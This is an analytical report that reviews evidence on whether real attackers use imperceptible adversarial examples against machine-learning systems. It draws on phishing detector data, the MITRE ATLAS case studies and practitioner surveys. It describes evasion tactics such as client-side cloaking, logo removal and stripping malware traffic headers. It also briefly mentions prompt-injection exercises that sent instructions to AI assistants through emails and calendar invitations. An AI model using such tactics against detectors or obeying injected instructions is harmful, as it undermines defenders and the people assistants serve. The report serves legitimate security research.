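Authors have hidden white text in their manuscripts, and gangs have sold morphed passports. The dermatologist who alters photographs of moles and the printer who adds noise to ballots are hypothetical. Hypothetical cases can show who might need an invisible change, but only records of attacks outside the laboratory can show whether anyone has used one.

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from an adversarial example. The gradients in the title are the calculation behind the panda picture. The researchers, who came from universities and from companies including Meta and Norton, developed many of their ideas from a 2022 seminar where people from industry kept remarking that "Real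 attackers guess".

The usual ways of fooling a model with a change too small to see rely on gradients or a large number of queries, so attackers who use neither are probably not making such changes. Gradient use alone doesn't show whether a change is visible, since an attacker can use gradients to design a conspicuous patch, or find a faint change without them by trial and error.

### Phishing pages that got past a detector

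Apruzzese and colleagues also obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector uses deep learning. In July 2022, the detector was unsure about some 9,000 phishing pages, which analysts had to check by hand. The vast majority looked unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers examined 100 of the others closely and found blurry logos, patterned backgrounds and other tricks that have been around for decades. They found no sign that anyone had used gradients.

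Visitors can see a blurry logo or a patterned background. The phishers may not have meant to fool the detector, since enlarging a small copy of a logo blurs it. Apruzzese and colleagues attribute most of the detector's failures to "natural" changes that its developers could not have predicted.

Two user studies by Yuan, Hao and colleagues suggest that many of these phishers did not take much care over appearances. The studies included 28 of the 100 pages, and people recognised these as phishing more often than they recognised ordinary phishing pages. Participants knew they were in a study about phishing, so they were probably more alert than most visitors.

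For *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, a security company gave Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) hundreds of phishing pages that had got past its detector. The researchers did not tell their 126 participants what the study was about. Most of the company's pages were "poorly crafted", but a few deceived almost everyone, including IT experts.

Later studies describe similarly simple methods. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of…* (2024), which analysed 6,000 detection failures, points out that a phisher can defeat a logo-based detector by leaving out the logo. *TraceScope* (2026) found phishers doing this with generic "security update" pages. One page aimed at Korean speakers warned that an account was restricted and asked for an email address and password, without naming any organisation. Existing visual detectors caught at most about 12% of such pages, while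 the paper's system, which also examines a page's code and behaviour, caught 56%.

Phishers hide some of their methods from victims, but they can do so without changing how the page looks. *CrawlPhish* examined 112,005 phishing websites from 2018 and 2019 and found that 31.3% used client-side cloaking, in which code in the visitor's browser decides whether to show the phishing page. A security company's software may get a harmless page while the victim gets the phishing page. The victim doesn't notice the cloaking, and the phisher doesn't have to stay within a perturbation budget.

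### Eight supposedly real cases

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, reviewed eight attacks that others had presented as real or practical. Most came from ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and the rest from well-known research. They left out attacks that relied only on human effort and cases with no detailed account elsewhere. For each of the eight, they asked whether it happened outside research, whether the attacker meant harm, and whether there was an easier way to achieve the same thing.

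| Case | Who did it | Did a person have to miss a change? |
|---|---|---|
| Adding text from an antivirus program's list of trusted files to malware | Outsiders who disclosed the weakness | No, software checks the file |
| Copying a translation model by sending it sentences | Academics | No |
| Finding a face recognition service's code and training data online | Outsiders who disclosed the weakness | No |
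| Wearing a hat with a printed patch to avoid recognition | Academics | No, the patch is obvious |
| Building a copy of a spam filter to find emails that pass it | Outsiders who disclosed the weakness | No, the recipient only has to read the email |
| Using stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a Chinese tax office's face check | Criminals | No, software checked the face |
| Copying Google's search results | Microsoft, according to Google | No |
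| Playing a sound while speaking to fool a voice check | Academics | Only if someone else was listening |

The last column, on whether the attacker needed people not to notice the change, is this report's assessment, not Raff and colleagues'. Six of the eight cases were research or disclosures of a weakness. The tax fraud was real and brought in $77 million, but the criminals used deepfakes to impersonate people instead of making small changes to a picture. Microsoft denied copying Google's results in the way Google described, and neither company needed machine learning for what it did.

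An attack that fools a model, like the hat, may still work poorly in practice. Raff and colleagues note that everyone nearby can see from an obvious sticker that the wearer is trying to hide, which may attract more attention than an ordinary face. To avoid this, the wearer would only need a hat that looks less suspicious.

### Counting cases in MITRE's catalogue

MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, runs ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on machine learning. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) lists 33 case studies as of September 2025. In the July 2026 release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the case studies are numbered from 0 to 67. Many of them are not crimes. MITRE's *threat informed defense to secure ai* (2024) explains that the cases come from real attacks or realistic exercises, in which researchers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

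None of the first three or last ten case studies in the July 2026 release describes an attack that needed someone to look at the altered input and miss the change. Thirteen cases are too few for strong conclusions about the whole catalogue. Even if they were a random sample, finding none would be consistent with such attacks making up as much as about 21% of the catalogue.

Twelve of the 13 were exercises. In one, researchers at Palo Alto Networks removed fields from the headers of malware's web traffic until a detector classified it as harmless. No person would normally read that traffic. In three others, researchers sent instructions to an AI assistant through emails or calendar invitations. Hiding the instructions could help because the assistant's owner might read the message first, but the attacks worked even if the owner never opened it.

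The only real incident among the 13 involved VirusTotal, a website where people share suspicious files. Someone uploaded many altered versions of one kind of ransomware, some of which no longer ran. Researchers at McAfee noticed because so many arrived in a short time. The attacker did nothing to hide the volume, and their purpose is unknown.

Schneier (2023) wrote in *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Tesla had all faced adversarial attacks on their production systems in the previous three years. Researchers may have carried out all of those attacks, so the claim shows that the systems were vulnerable, but not that criminals exploited them or needed to hide the changes from people.

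### Would anyone know?

An attack that nobody notices may never enter a database. Records may therefore omit invisible changes more often than any other kind of attack, and a lack of reports is what we would expect if such attacks worked well.

Suppose that one attack in ten uses an invisible change, and that investigators discover 2% of those attacks but 50% of all others. The share of invisible changes among the recorded attacks would be

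(0.1 × 0.02) / (0.1 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.4%

A record of 100 attacks would then have about a 64% chance of containing no invisible changes. If investigators discovered both kinds equally often, that chance would be less than 0.01%. The figures are invented, but they show that a record without invisible changes means little unless we know how likely investigators were to discover each kind of attack.

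This problem affects the best evidence about phishing. The detector that Draganovic and colleagues describe scores each page on how closely it resembles a known brand's page. It blocks pages with high scores and lets through those with low scores, while analysts check the rest. Apruzzese and colleagues also studied pages that a detector was unsure about. A phisher who had calculated an effective perturbation would aim for a low score, so analysts might never see the page. The 100 pages are therefore good evidence that crude tricks confuse a detector, but weaker evidence that nobody uses better ones.

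Apruzzese and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out gradient-based attacks in practice, writing "Maybe real attackers do compute gradients". They call for research into how investigators could recognise adversarial examples after an attack.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) says there is no concrete evidence that a real attacker has used gradients to evade software that detects network intrusions. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) says that researchers could not identify an attacker who computes gradients. Both papers rely on earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues for this point, so they do not add independent evidence for it.

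### Crude methods cost less

Invisible attacks may also be rare, even counting those nobody discovers, because attackers choose the easiest method that works, and crude methods often work. Malware authors, for example, can disguise a program with a packer, a widely available tool that scrambles a file's contents. Raff and colleagues say this is easier than using machine learning to craft malware that a detector will miss. They also point out that someone who wanted to change a patient's diagnosis could alter the medical record instead of the scan.

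An attacker usually has to defeat more than one model. Apruzzese and colleagues describe spam detection at Facebook as four layers that combine machine learning with other methods. The first layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that send many test messages to learn how the system responds. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few messages reach. The system does not respond at once, so spammers may not know what gave them away. A small change that fools one model might not get past the other layers.

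A 2021 contest gives some idea of how skilled attackers approach a detector they cannot inspect. Teams had to get phishing pages past it with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-place team used 608 and was the first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers often judge an attack by how many queries it needs, but a criminal who is short of time might prefer the third-place team's method.

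Most companies also give outsiders too little access for the attacks that researchers study. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 271 people who work with AI. Only 4.1% described systems that would allow a white-box attack, in which outsiders can both examine the model and submit inputs. The figure was 34.6% for attacks that do not require access to the model itself.

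| Queries allowed | Respondents | Black-box attack papers needing that many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | About 16% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | – |
| Unlimited | About 16% | – |

The attacks in eight of the 11 papers compared needed a number of queries that few companies set as their limit. About a quarter of respondents described systems with higher limits or none, where the attacks would still work. Almost half of the respondents also said they adapted models from other organisations, so an attacker might prepare an attack on the original model. But Raff and colleagues cite an evaluation in which attackers with such partial knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for those with full knowledge. The survey does not show whether attackers have used any of these methods.

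*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) attacks a commercial system by using gradients to choose which parts of a file to change. It suggests that a real attacker might instead make random changes and keep the ones that work best. In both cases the attacker has to fool software, so it hardly matters whether a person could see the changes.

The effort that adversarial attacks require may not protect these systems forever. Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, says in a comment reproduced by Apruzzese and colleagues that building a tool that produces varied attacks without leaving an obvious signature is harder than calculating an adversarial example. Raff and colleagues expect adversarial attacks to eventually become the easiest option if companies improve only their other defences.

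People who are not criminals already use gradients on a large scale, through tools such as Fawkes and Glaze. They did not have to know any machine learning, because someone else had built the tools and given them away. Criminals might use gradients too if they had an equally convenient tool and a reason to prefer it to using a blurry logo.

### Traces of an invisible attack

Even an invisible change can leave evidence. A bank customer may not notice anything odd about a phishing page but will probably notice the missing money. *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails* (Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, 2025) uses phishing messages that employees at five companies reported over ten months, after the messages had passed every security filter. Unlike the analysts' queue of uncertain pages, such reports include attacks that software missed completely, but they leave out messages that nobody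 recognised as phishing.

A company can also look for mistakes without waiting for complaints. Raff and colleagues recommend taking random samples of a model's decisions and having people check them carefully. This should work well against small changes, because a person still sees what the picture really shows and can tell that the model got it wrong. If p is the share of inputs that are successful attacks, the chance that n random checks find none is

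(1 − p)ⁿ

If a company checked 3,000 decisions and found no errors, it could be 95% confident that the rate p was below about 0.1%. That is reassuring for a small business, but a platform that receives 10 million uploads a day could still face up to 10,000 successful attacks daily.

Such a limit also helps a company judge whether a defence is worth some loss of ordinary accuracy, as Goodfellow suggested. Under the simplest assumptions of Raff and colleagues, it is worthwhile only if the loss is less than the undefended model's accuracy multiplied by the share of inputs that are attacks. If that model is right 95% of the time and 1% of inputs are attacks, the defended model must be right more than 94.05% of the time. If only 0.1% are attacks, the loss must be less than a tenth of a percentage point. A bank might accept a larger loss, because a mistake caused by a thief can cost far more than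 an ordinary one.

Investigators can also search old files, as researchers did for hidden text in manuscripts and résumés. A platform that keeps its uploads can run new detectors on them years later. It may also have logs of the many similar pictures an attacker submitted before one got through, unless the attacker prepared the attack on another model.

Random checks would help least against the dishonest dermatologist, because a second opinion on a borderline mole might not reveal the model's mistake. The patient has no reason to complain about a bill the insurer paid, so the insurer would have to search the photographs for the noise.
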